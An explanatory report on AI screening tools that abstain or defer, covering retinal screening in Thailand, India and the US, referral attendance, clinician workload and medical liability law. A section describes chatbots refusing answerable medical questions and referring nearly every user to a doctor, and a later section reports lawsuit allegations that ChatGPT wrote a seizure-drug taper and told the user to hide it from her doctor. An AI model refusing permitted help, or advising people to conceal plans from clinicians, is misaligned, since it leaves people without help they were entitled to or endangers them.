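Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients with diabetes, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to 10 weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses used the system at 11 clinics, which the researchers visited over eight months.

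Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a quality threshold. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39% for Thailand without explaining what the range covers. Differences in lighting and equipment between clinics could produce a range that wide.

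At first, every patient with an unreadable image had to see an ophthalmologist at another clinic on another day. Nurses resented this when they believed the eye was healthy, and some lost time retaking or editing photographs. According to NZ Optics, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they worried about the patients' time, costs and travel. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours.

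The nurses may have been wrong about some of those eyes, since patients with unreadable images often have a problem. Google still changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether a visit was necessary. Beede (2020) writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures.

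*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the accuracy study that ran alongside the fieldwork, with results for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of vision-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work. It led to the referral of 2,412 patients (31.5%), but that total combines referrals for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, unreadable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many people had to travel only because the system had declined.

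In their commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), Amy Yuan and Aaron Lee wrote that better attendance after an on-the-spot result was "implied but unproven". They also warned that referred patients might not be able to get specialist care. By October 2024, Google was working with Thailand's health ministry to bring the system into public hospitals (HIT Consultant, 2024).

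### No-result rates in other clinics

The same system has screened more than 600,000 people in southern India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient. The AI could not grade 20.9% of them, while a panel of ophthalmologists could not grade 13.1%. The panel could therefore grade at least 351 of the 947 photographs the AI rejected (37%). The AI rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients. Google had set a high image-quality threshold to give the diagnostic model better images, and Brant and colleagues note that each institution could adjust it.

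American primary care clinics have reported even higher rates of exams without a result. *Dilation Before Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Performed in the Primary Care Setting*, by Yun, Schell and colleagues, describes a family clinic in Ohio where IDx-DR gave no result for 36% of exams, compared with 4% of patients in the device's trial. After the clinic began offering dilating eye drops to patients over 64 and to those whose earlier exam had failed, the rate fell to 22%.

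At Temple University in Philadelphia, 42.5% of photographs from nine primary care sites were unusable, compared with 14.5% from two eye clinics, according to The Hospitalist. The eye clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. Some of those pictures showed an eyelid or the curtains, so a more lenient threshold would not have made them usable.

A tool can also decline too rarely. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, an Indian study of 686 eyes, human graders found 50 eyes unreadable, 21 of which had cataracts. The AI rejected only four of the 50 and graded every eye with a cataract. Its no-result rate was under 1%, but it missed about a fifth of the disease that needed referral.

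### Whether patients go to the second appointment

Attendance varies widely between programs. Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) followed older adults in northern India during the COVID-19 pandemic (*Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*). The other figures in the table come from a West Virginia program with human readers (*Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia*), a Rwandan trial described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* of the disease, an IDx-DR program reported by ConsultantLive, and a trial in young people (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*).

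| Program | Reason for referral | Attended |
|---|---|---|
| Northern India, aged 60 and over | Disease or unreadable image | 23/159 (14%) |
| Rwanda, immediate AI result | AI result met referral criteria | 51.5% |
| West Virginia, human readers | Disease | 152/289 (53%) |
| IDx-DR program | Disease | 93/145 (64%) |
| Trial in young people | Disease | 16/25 (64%) |

Only the first row includes patients without a result, and it mixes them with patients who had disease. Clinics most need the attendance rate for patients without a result alone. It is probably lower than the rate after a positive result, because a patient who hears that the computer couldn't read the photograph has less reason to take a day off work. *In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging Was Found to Increase Screening* (Dahlan, Suman and colleagues, 2023) reports that patients with more severe disease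 were more likely to come back.

Those patients also lose one of the main benefits of AI screening, which is a higher chance of following up on a referral. In the Rwandan trial, 51.5% of patients attended their referral appointment after an immediate AI result, compared with 39.6% after a delayed human one. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, which pooled six studies, found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral with AI-assisted screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The effect was largest in programs that had switched from referring patients routinely to referring only those who needed it. A tool that rejects a third of its images moves a program back towards routine referral.

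Distance and practical help also affect whether referred patients attend follow-up. *From Algorithm to Care*, a paper on glaucoma screening, cites a program in Odisha, India, in which 58% of people referred from community sites attended a further examination, compared with 96% of those referred within the main hospital. In a New York trial, help from a patient navigator raised attendance from 38% to 52%.

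### What stricter rejection gains and loses

Suppose a program screens 10,000 people and the tool gives no result for 1,500 of them (15%). The clinic refers all 1,500 to a specialist, and half attend. If 20% of the 1,500 have retinopathy, 150 of the 300 people with the disease don't see a specialist.

The first two assumptions are realistic. In West Virginia, 15.6% of patients had no readable photograph of either eye, and attendance is often about half. The 20% is less certain. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first images were unreadable. At their next screening, 10% had retinopathy, 62% did not, and 28% still had unreadable images, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 38%.

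A program has to compare those 150 people with the errors the tool would have made if it had answered in order to judge the tool's threshold. Suppose the tool would have detected 75% of the disease in the rejected images and correctly cleared 80% of the healthy patients. Abstaining would then have prevented 75 missed cases and 240 false alarms. But patients with a positive result also have to attend, and the table assumes that 64% of them do. The last row follows Thailand's revised protocol. It assumes that specialists can read 37% of the rejected images, as in India, that they read them correctly, and that disease is equally common in the images they can't read.

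| What happens to the 1,500 | Referred | Visits | Disease seen by a specialist | Disease unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool abstains, everyone referred | 1,500 | 750 | 150 | 150 |
| Tool answers anyway | 465 | 298 | 144 | 156 |
| Tool abstains, specialist reads the image first | 1,056 | 544 | 166 | 134 |

Abstaining and answering leave almost the same number of people with untreated disease, but abstaining takes two and a half times as many visits. However, 75 of the 156 people in the second row were given a false all-clear and have no reason to seek help, while everyone in the first row at least knows that the test failed.

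If *s* is the tool's sensitivity on the rejected images, *a*₊ the attendance rate after a positive result and *a*₀ the rate after no result, abstaining gets more people with disease to a specialist only if

*a*₀ > *s* × *a*₊.

Here the limit is 0.75 × 0.64, or 48%. If only 35% of patients attended after no result, abstaining would leave 195 people with disease unseen, well above the 156. If 96% attended, as at the Odisha hospital, it would leave 12. A program can therefore gain much more from offering the examination in the same building than from adjusting the threshold.

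A visit that finds no retinopathy can still be useful if it finds another eye disease. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a figure that 50% of patients with unreadable images have significant eye disease of any kind. *From Algorithm to Care* recommends a separate route for patients whose cataracts block the view, with cataract and suspected glaucoma assessed together.

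### The load on clinicians

Unreadable images can take up more of a specialist's time than suspected disease does. In *A 15 month experience with a primary care-based telemedicine screening program*, in which people read the photographs, 54.9% of referrals were made because the reader couldn't assess at least one eye.

The amount of work left for people also depends on the tool. The review in Retinal Physician describes a test of eight commercial systems on about 200,000 English screening visits. The systems flagged between 23% and 74% of visits for a person to check. England screens 2.2 million people each year, so at those rates human graders would have to check between about half a million and 1.6 million visits. The review doesn't separate abstentions from suspected disease, but both add to the graders' work.

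A small rise in the no-result rate can make a queue much longer. In the simplest mathematical model, in which cases arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average time from arrival to finished review is

1 / (reviews possible per day − cases arriving per day).

Suppose a clinic screens 100 people a day and has staff to review 20. If the tool gives no result for 15% of them, the average case takes a fifth of a working day to get through review. At 19%, it takes a full day. At 21%, the queue grows by about one patient a day, so after a year of 250 working days about 250 people are waiting. Staff may respond by reviewing each case faster, which makes errors more likely in the cases that were hardest for the tool.

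### Chatbots that refuse or refer everyone

A chatbot can refuse a question it could have answered, or answer but still send the user to a doctor. In the tests described earlier, Qwen2.5 7B often refused exam questions that contained all the necessary facts, and ChatGPT Health often sent people with non-urgent problems to a doctor.

Reis and colleagues found that 97% of replies to real patient questions included advice to see a professional, though about a third of the questions were of low urgency. Even if all the replies without that advice went to low-urgency questions, about nine in ten replies to those questions still included it. The advice wasn't always wrong, because some of those problems suited a later appointment. But if a service receives 1,000 questions a day with the same share of low urgency, and one in ten people who get the advice for a low-urgency question act on it, that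 adds about 30 appointments a day that could have waited or weren't needed.

Users who see the same advice under every reply may stop reading it, much as hospital staff stop reacting to alarms that sound too often. The chatbot studies described above did not test this. Researchers graded the replies but did not study how people act on them, so the results don't show whether someone who gets a refusal calls a clinic, tries another chatbot or waits. A trial could test this by randomly assigning users to a chatbot that always recommends a doctor or one that does so only when the symptoms call for it, then counting how many people with urgent symptoms sought care.

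Diabetic eye screening offers weak evidence about whether patients follow advice to seek care elsewhere. In an Australian study, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, the most common reason patients gave for not seeing an eye specialist was that they had forgotten the advice to go, even though they had received it in person and it concerned their own eyes.

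### Thin evidence of injury

The evidence on excessive deferral consists mostly of rejected images, long waits and missed appointments. It includes no well-documented case of a patient losing their sight because a tool declined, comparable to the case of the man with bromide poisoning. Such a case would be hard to recognize, because if a patient goes blind after missing an appointment, their record shows a missed appointment, and nobody may ask why the clinic referred them.

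The delays could still be dangerous for a minority. Brant and colleagues cite evidence that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new blood vessels grow, go blind within five years. In their sample, about 21% of the readable photographs with retinopathy showed severe or proliferative disease. If the same proportion applied to the 150 unseen people in the example, about 32 would need treatment or close monitoring. Some would be caught at their next screening, so 32 is not an estimate of how many would lose their sight.

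### Spotting excessive deferral in monitoring

An overall no-result rate can look acceptable even when one clinic or age group gets very few answers. Clinics should therefore check the rate for each of these groups. The cause of a high rate in one group often suggests how to reduce it.

| What to compare | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by site | Philadelphia: 57.5% of photographs in primary care, 85.5% in eye clinics | Retrain photographers and check their work |
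| Coverage by age | India: 67.5% over 60, 85.1% at 60 and under | Offer eye drops earlier |
| Rejected images that a specialist can read | India: at least 37% | Relax the threshold, or have a specialist read them first |
| Attendance by place of referral | Odisha: 58% from the community, 96% within the hospital | Examine patients on the same day and site |

Coverage by device matters because equipment varies widely. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven camera models in Thailand's national program, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. A threshold that suits the newest camera could reject most images from the oldest.

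The third row of the table is the most direct test of whether a tool is too strict. If specialists can't read the rejected images either, the problem is the camera, the lighting, the photographer or the patient's eye. More than one specialist should read each image, because people disagree about which images are readable. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, individual readers rejected between 3% and 27% of images.

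Monthly figures also vary by chance. For a site that screens 200 patients a month and usually has a no-result rate of 15%, the standard deviation of the monthly rate is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or 2.5 percentage points. Chance could easily explain a month at 18%, but a month at 23% is more than three standard deviations above normal and should be investigated. Brant and colleagues' program had about 400 random images regraded each quarter, and a large screening service could do the same.

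Average time to review can understate delays because it leaves out patients who have not returned. In the Bronx program, patients who came back did so after an average of 345 days, but 45% had not come back by the end of the study. A clinic should report how many patients are still waiting after 30, 90 and 180 days, as a share of everyone the tool declined to assess.

Completed referrals have the same problem. The Australian researchers referred 28 people, reached 15 and found that 9 had attended, which is 60% of those they reached but 32% of those they referred. *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa* reports outcomes for 25 of 79 referred patients. Clinics should count unknown outcomes as a separate group and report patients without a result separately from those with suspected disease. They should also record what the specialist found, because a clinic that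 knows how many patients without a result were ill can replace the assumed 20% in the example with its own figure.

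## Who is liable when a tool answers wrongly or abstains

Clinics that track unanswered cases also create evidence. If a patient goes blind after a screening program fails to follow up on a missing result, a court will want to know who saw the message and what they did.

Courts have long dealt with doctors who follow bad advice or ignore good advice, so the law is fairly predictable when a tool answers wrongly, but not when it abstains. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026, *Medical Law Review*) reviews the English cases that bear on medical AI. None of the rulings it relies on involves an AI tool, so lawyers have to reason from older rules.

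### United States

Medical malpractice is mostly state law, and an injured patient can usually sue the clinician, the hospital, the manufacturer or all three.

To win a negligence claim against a clinician, the patient must prove that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague in the same field, and that this caused the injury. The patient usually needs expert witnesses to prove both points.

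A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence. In many states it also has duties of its own, such as maintaining safe equipment and supervising care. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital whose staff had failed to monitor a patient's broken leg properly or call in a specialist. By the same reasoning, a hospital could be negligent if it bought a tool without testing it, or set one up to defer cases to a service that was closed at night.

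Product liability makes a manufacturer responsible for a defective design or an inadequate warning. In most states, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by informing the physician instead of the patient. A manufacturer that tells clinicians when its tool is unreliable therefore strengthens its defense and makes it harder for a clinician to claim they didn't know.

Courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product," which complicates claims against AI manufacturers. The Supreme Court has also barred many state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's strictest review. That protection generally doesn't extend to devices that the FDA clears because they resemble an existing product. Most AI devices reach the market through this kind of clearance.

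### European Union

Negligence law differs between EU countries, but product liability is largely uniform. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly covers software. A patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

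Several of its rules are relevant to tools that abstain:

- Courts must consider the product's labeling, instructions and foreseeable use, and the needs of its intended users. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so.
- A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
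- A court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.
- A clinician's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though the patient's own fault can.
- A better version of a tool does not make the old one defective. But a manufacturer that still controls its software can be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

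A hospital could also become a manufacturer under the directive if it builds its own tool, or if it substantially modifies someone else's and puts it into service. Lowering a confidence threshold so that a tool abstains less often might count as a substantial modification if it increased the risk in a way the original manufacturer had not foreseen. That is an inference, and a public hospital could reply that the directive requires the tool to be used in the course of a commercial activity, and that its own use was not commercial.

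#### When the new rules start

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products, so most injuries from tools now in use will fall under them for some time.

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to pass laws that put the directive into effect, and many will miss the deadline. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted the countries at each stage:

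| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Finished | 3 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12 |
| Early steps | 7 |
| No known progress | 5 |

Germany has since moved into the first group. Its parliament scheduled the final vote for October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the new law applies from December 9 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament as of December 4 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive doesn't normally create duties between private parties until a country has adopted it, so an Austrian patient who sues a software company may have to rely on the old law for now.

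#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped patients who sue over carelessness instead of a defect. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. The directive would have let courts presume some facts that a patient could not prove because an AI system was opaque. In the proposal, the Commission also stated that a clinician who acts on AI advice raises no special difficulty for liability law. Berz disagrees because clinicians often can't tell when a system has learned a false pattern.

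The proposal could return. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading center-right member said the AI Act was enough. For now, a patient who sues a European hospital for using a tool carelessly depends on national law.

### United Kingdom

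Under English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did (*Bolam*, 1957) and that opinion has a logical basis (*Bolitho*, 1997). Courts give national guidelines a lot of weight as evidence, and a doctor who departs from them should be able to explain why.

For AI, Berz argues that average accuracy alone can't create a duty to use a tool or follow its output. In her view, such a duty arises only if three conditions hold:

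1. The tool has regulatory approval and suits the patient.
2. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the National Health Service, has endorsed it.
3. Clinicians can learn about its limits before they use it, and can understand in clinical terms why it produced a particular output.

This is her proposal, not a rule that courts have adopted. It also leaves out generative AI, so it says little about chatbots.

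Great Britain's product liability law is still the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European rules. It is unsettled whether the Act covers software supplied without a physical object. Northern Ireland must adopt the new directive by the EU deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so a patient in Belfast may have a stronger claim against a software company than one in London.

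### The tool is confidently wrong and the clinician follows it

The clinician can face a negligence claim in all three systems, because a tool's wrong recommendation is not in itself a defense. The court will ask whether a reasonable colleague would have relied on it. Berz gives the example of a doctor who orders no further tests because a tool failed to flag a brain tumor. If NICE had recommended the tool, relying on it would usually be reasonable, but it might not be if the patient was outside the tool's intended scope or the symptoms clearly pointed to a tumor.

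The hospital risks liability if it knew, or should have known, that the tool performed badly on its patients. For example, a hospital that ignored a sudden tripling of its mammography recall rate would find it hard to claim that it was supervising the software.

The patient could argue that the manufacturer should have used a safer design, one that would have abstained. In many US states, the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and a stricter confidence threshold is an obvious candidate. But the manufacturer can reply that a stricter threshold would have withheld many correct answers, as in the monitoring example above. The patient's case would be stronger if the device had computed a low confidence score and not shown it to anyone. How a court would weigh these points is an open question.

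### The tool is right and the clinician overrides it

A clinician has no general duty to obey an AI tool. According to Berz, doctors in England may have to justify overriding a tool that meets her three conditions. Good reasons include evidence that the tool performs poorly in patients like the one being treated, but not "mere unease". Doctors should at least consider a confident recommendation within the tool's scope.

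Froomkin and colleagues predicted in the *Arizona Law Review* in 2019 that malpractice law would come to require machine diagnosis in some areas once machines were demonstrably better than people. Berz objects that a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor being sued. She also worries that a duty to use tools based on their average performance would sacrifice patients from groups in which the tools do badly.

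The manufacturer faces little legal risk in this situation because its product was right. It might still face a claim if the tool raised so many false alarms that clinicians reasonably stopped trusting it. As the employer, the hospital usually shares the clinician's liability.

### The tool abstains and the clinician misses the disease

A clinician who receives no answer from the tool must still meet the ordinary standard of care, because that standard existed before the tool did. Whether the abstention raises the standard is still untested.

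When a tool abstains, a patient's lawyer could argue that the message was a warning to take extra care or call a specialist. The clinician could answer that it contained no evidence of disease. Which argument is stronger would probably depend on the wording. A clinician who does nothing after reading "ask the on-call lung specialist to review within one hour" looks careless, but "The model defers to you" gives little guidance.

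Hospital policy can also affect liability. Berz suggests that hospitals could automatically escalate cases to human review in high-stakes settings such as emergency care, particularly when a tool reports low confidence. English courts already expect doctors to explain departures from established protocols, so they would probably treat a written escalation rule the same way. A hospital that adopts such a rule without enough staff to follow it could therefore weaken its legal position.

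The manufacturer risks liability if its message misleads. Jabbour and colleagues observed a rise in missed diagnoses that was not statistically significant, but a patient could still cite it to argue that manufacturers should have known about the risk and warned that a missing score isn't a negative finding. Under the EU directive, the patient would make the same argument about the product's presentation and the needs of its users.

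### The tool abstains and nobody acts

When a tool abstains, the hospital or clinic is probably the most exposed to liability, because there may be no individual who made a decision. The patient can argue that the hospital or clinic had no system for handling cases the tool left unanswered. In the US, this claim rests on the hospital's own duty to organize care.

English law offers a partial precedent in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018). A receptionist told a man with a head injury to expect a wait of four to five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the hospital trust had breached its duty by giving him misleading information. A clinic that tells a patient "no problems found" when its screening tool returned no result makes a similar mistake.

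A manufacturer can defend itself by pointing to clear instructions, but not if its tool abstains without alerting the user. Under IDx-DR's labeling, staff should retest or refer patients who get no result, and a clinic that ignores this will struggle to blame the device.

If the clinic referred the patient but the patient did not go, the patient's own fault may reduce the compensation. The clinic would have to show that it had explained the referral properly.

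#### Proving that the delay caused the harm

Delay often only lowers a patient's chance of recovery, and a claim for that loss can fail. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and his cancer treatment started nine months late. The delay cut his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived long term even with prompt treatment. Many US states instead allow patients to claim for the lost chance itself.

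Suppose a retinal tool abstains, nobody follows up, and the patient's chance of keeping their sight falls from 80% to 40%. If the patient goes blind, an English court could find that the delay probably caused it, because without the delay the patient would more likely than not have kept their sight. If the chance had fallen from 45% to 5%, the drop would be the same 40 points, but the claim would probably fail because the patient was already more likely than not to go blind. Tools that abstain too often may therefore harm many patients without leading to many successful lawsuits.

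### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Researchers have tested how members of the public assign blame when a radiologist and an AI tool disagree. A study led by Brown University researchers and published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and was being sued. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, gives the share who held the radiologist liable:

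| Missed condition | AI missed it too | AI flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The gaps are 23 and 15 percentage points. If the groups were equal in size and each person judged one case, each figure comes from about 130 people, so each gap has a margin of error of about 11 points. Both effects look real, but their size is uncertain. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

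Some participants were told that the AI had a *false discovery rate* of 50%, meaning that half of its alerts were false alarms. In the brain bleed case, this lowered the share who blamed the radiologist for overriding the AI from 72.9% to 48.8%, about the same as when the AI had also missed the bleed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew the error rates. A rate of 50% is easy to understand and makes an override look sensible, so the effect might be much smaller for a tool with few false alarms.

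#### Reading the scan twice

A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the order of work also matters. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. In one version, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the AI flagged the scan before the radiologist judged it normal. In the other, the radiologist read the scan once without the AI and again with its output.

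Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after a single reading, compared with 53% after two readings, the first without AI, even though the error and the injury were the same. Reading first without AI may also protect against automation bias, but it takes more time, and looking good to a jury is not a sufficient reason for a department to adopt it.

All these participants judged a short written case. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and many claims settle before trial. The studies are therefore better evidence of which way people's reactions shift than of how often radiologists would lose in court.

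#### What this might mean for abstention

Neither experiment included a tool that abstained, so what follows is inference. If a tool abstained, the radiologist could not argue that the AI also missed the abnormality, and the patient could not argue that the radiologist ignored a correct alert. Jurors might then judge the radiologist much as they would without AI, unless the abstention message included an instruction to act that nobody followed.

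Error rates could also hurt the defense. In the IDx-DR trial, patients without a result were much more likely to have the disease than those the device cleared, and a jury could hold that against a clinic that ignored missing results. Researchers could test this by adding two groups to the same experiment, one with only a "no result" message and one with an instruction to get a specialist's review within an hour.

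### Lawsuits over chatbot advice

The lawsuits over medical chatbots mostly allege that the chatbots answered when they should have declined. OpenAI has yet to respond fully in court to the allegations below.

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults. Iowa's complaint alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports the claim that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be agreeable and then abused the trust this created. Florida had already sued in June.

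OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Most of the reply is about young users and doesn't address medical advice to adults.

In a consumer protection suit, unlike a malpractice claim, a state typically tries to show that a company misled the public and doesn't have to prove that a particular answer injured a particular patient. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safer for health questions than it was, the states could win even if nobody could reconstruct what went wrong in any one conversation. A company could reduce that risk by publishing how often its chatbot fails to ask for missing facts or to recommend urgent care.

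Individual plaintiffs have to connect the advice to an injury. CBS News reported that a Florida man who nearly died from a blood clot in his lungs accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license and failing to protect people who ask about their health. Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor*, quotes the phrase "extremely dangerous medical recommendations". Another suit claims that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

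The most serious of these medical claims concerns the death of a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI in a California state court in late October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They also allege that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue it even after she had seizures, as Guetta (2026) reports in ynet's *Don't tell the doctor*. OpenAI said that newer versions are better at recognizing situations that need urgent attention.

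If the allegations are true, the chatbot might have prevented her death by deferring at either of two points. It could have declined to write the schedule and referred her to the prescribing doctor, or told her to get urgent help when the seizures began. A refusal alone would have been less useful, since she might have stopped the drug on her own without learning that this was dangerous.

In Europe, a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's bad answer is a defect in the software or just bad information. The new directive covers software, even if the company supplies it for free. But in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old rules, that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product.

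### Records that decide who was at fault

English courts can hold missing records against the party that should have kept them. Berz cites *Keefe* (2010), in which the court viewed a worker's evidence more favorably because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements. In *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), a call log was missing, but nobody had a duty to keep it, and the court refused to draw an adverse inference. Berz infers that a hospital that uses an opaque tool and keeps no record of its outputs could be treated like the employer in *Keefe*.

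From August 2028, the AI Act will require hospitals that use high-risk AI medical devices to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That is too short for litigation, because a patient can sue under the product liability directive within three years of learning about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to sue normally expires 10 years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Hospitals should keep these logs for at least as long as the related medical records.

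For each abstention, the log should contain:

- the time, the software version, the threshold in force and the reason the tool gave
- the exact message that staff saw
- the name of the reviewer, the deadline and the time of the review
- what the reviewer decided and why
- what the clinic told the patient, and whether the patient attended any follow-up

A named reviewer matters because people sharing an inbox can each assume that someone else has read the message. Naming a reviewer also helps the hospital notice an overdue case before the patient is harmed. For answered cases, the log should include the confidence score and the reason for any override, because without that reason a careful decision to reject the tool's advice looks the same as carelessness.

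A complete log can also help the patient, for example by proving that a message sat unread for three weeks. But without one, a hospital that acted promptly may be unable to prove it.

### Contract terms

A contract between a hospital and a vendor can divide the cost of a claim, but the EU directive forbids a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured patient. Reed Smith advises companies to review their terms on indemnities, software updates and access to information. For a tool that abstains, a hospital should look for these terms:

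| Term | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Error and no-result rates, overall and by patient group, updated with each version | Shows what the hospital knew, and may explain an override to a jury |
| Notice before any change to the threshold or quality filter | Lets the hospital retest the tool and adjust staffing |
| Access to logs, including confidence scores that users don't see | Without it, the hospital may be unable to defend itself |
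| A written list of who may change settings | A hospital that changes them may take on the manufacturer's liability |
| An indemnity for defects in the tool | Otherwise the hospital may bear the cost of the vendor's mistake |

Hospitals should be wary of a clause that makes clinicians responsible for every decision "regardless of output". Such a clause may be reasonable if the tool shows its uncertainty and explains its abstentions. But if the vendor withholds the tool's error rates, the hospital accepts a risk it cannot measure.
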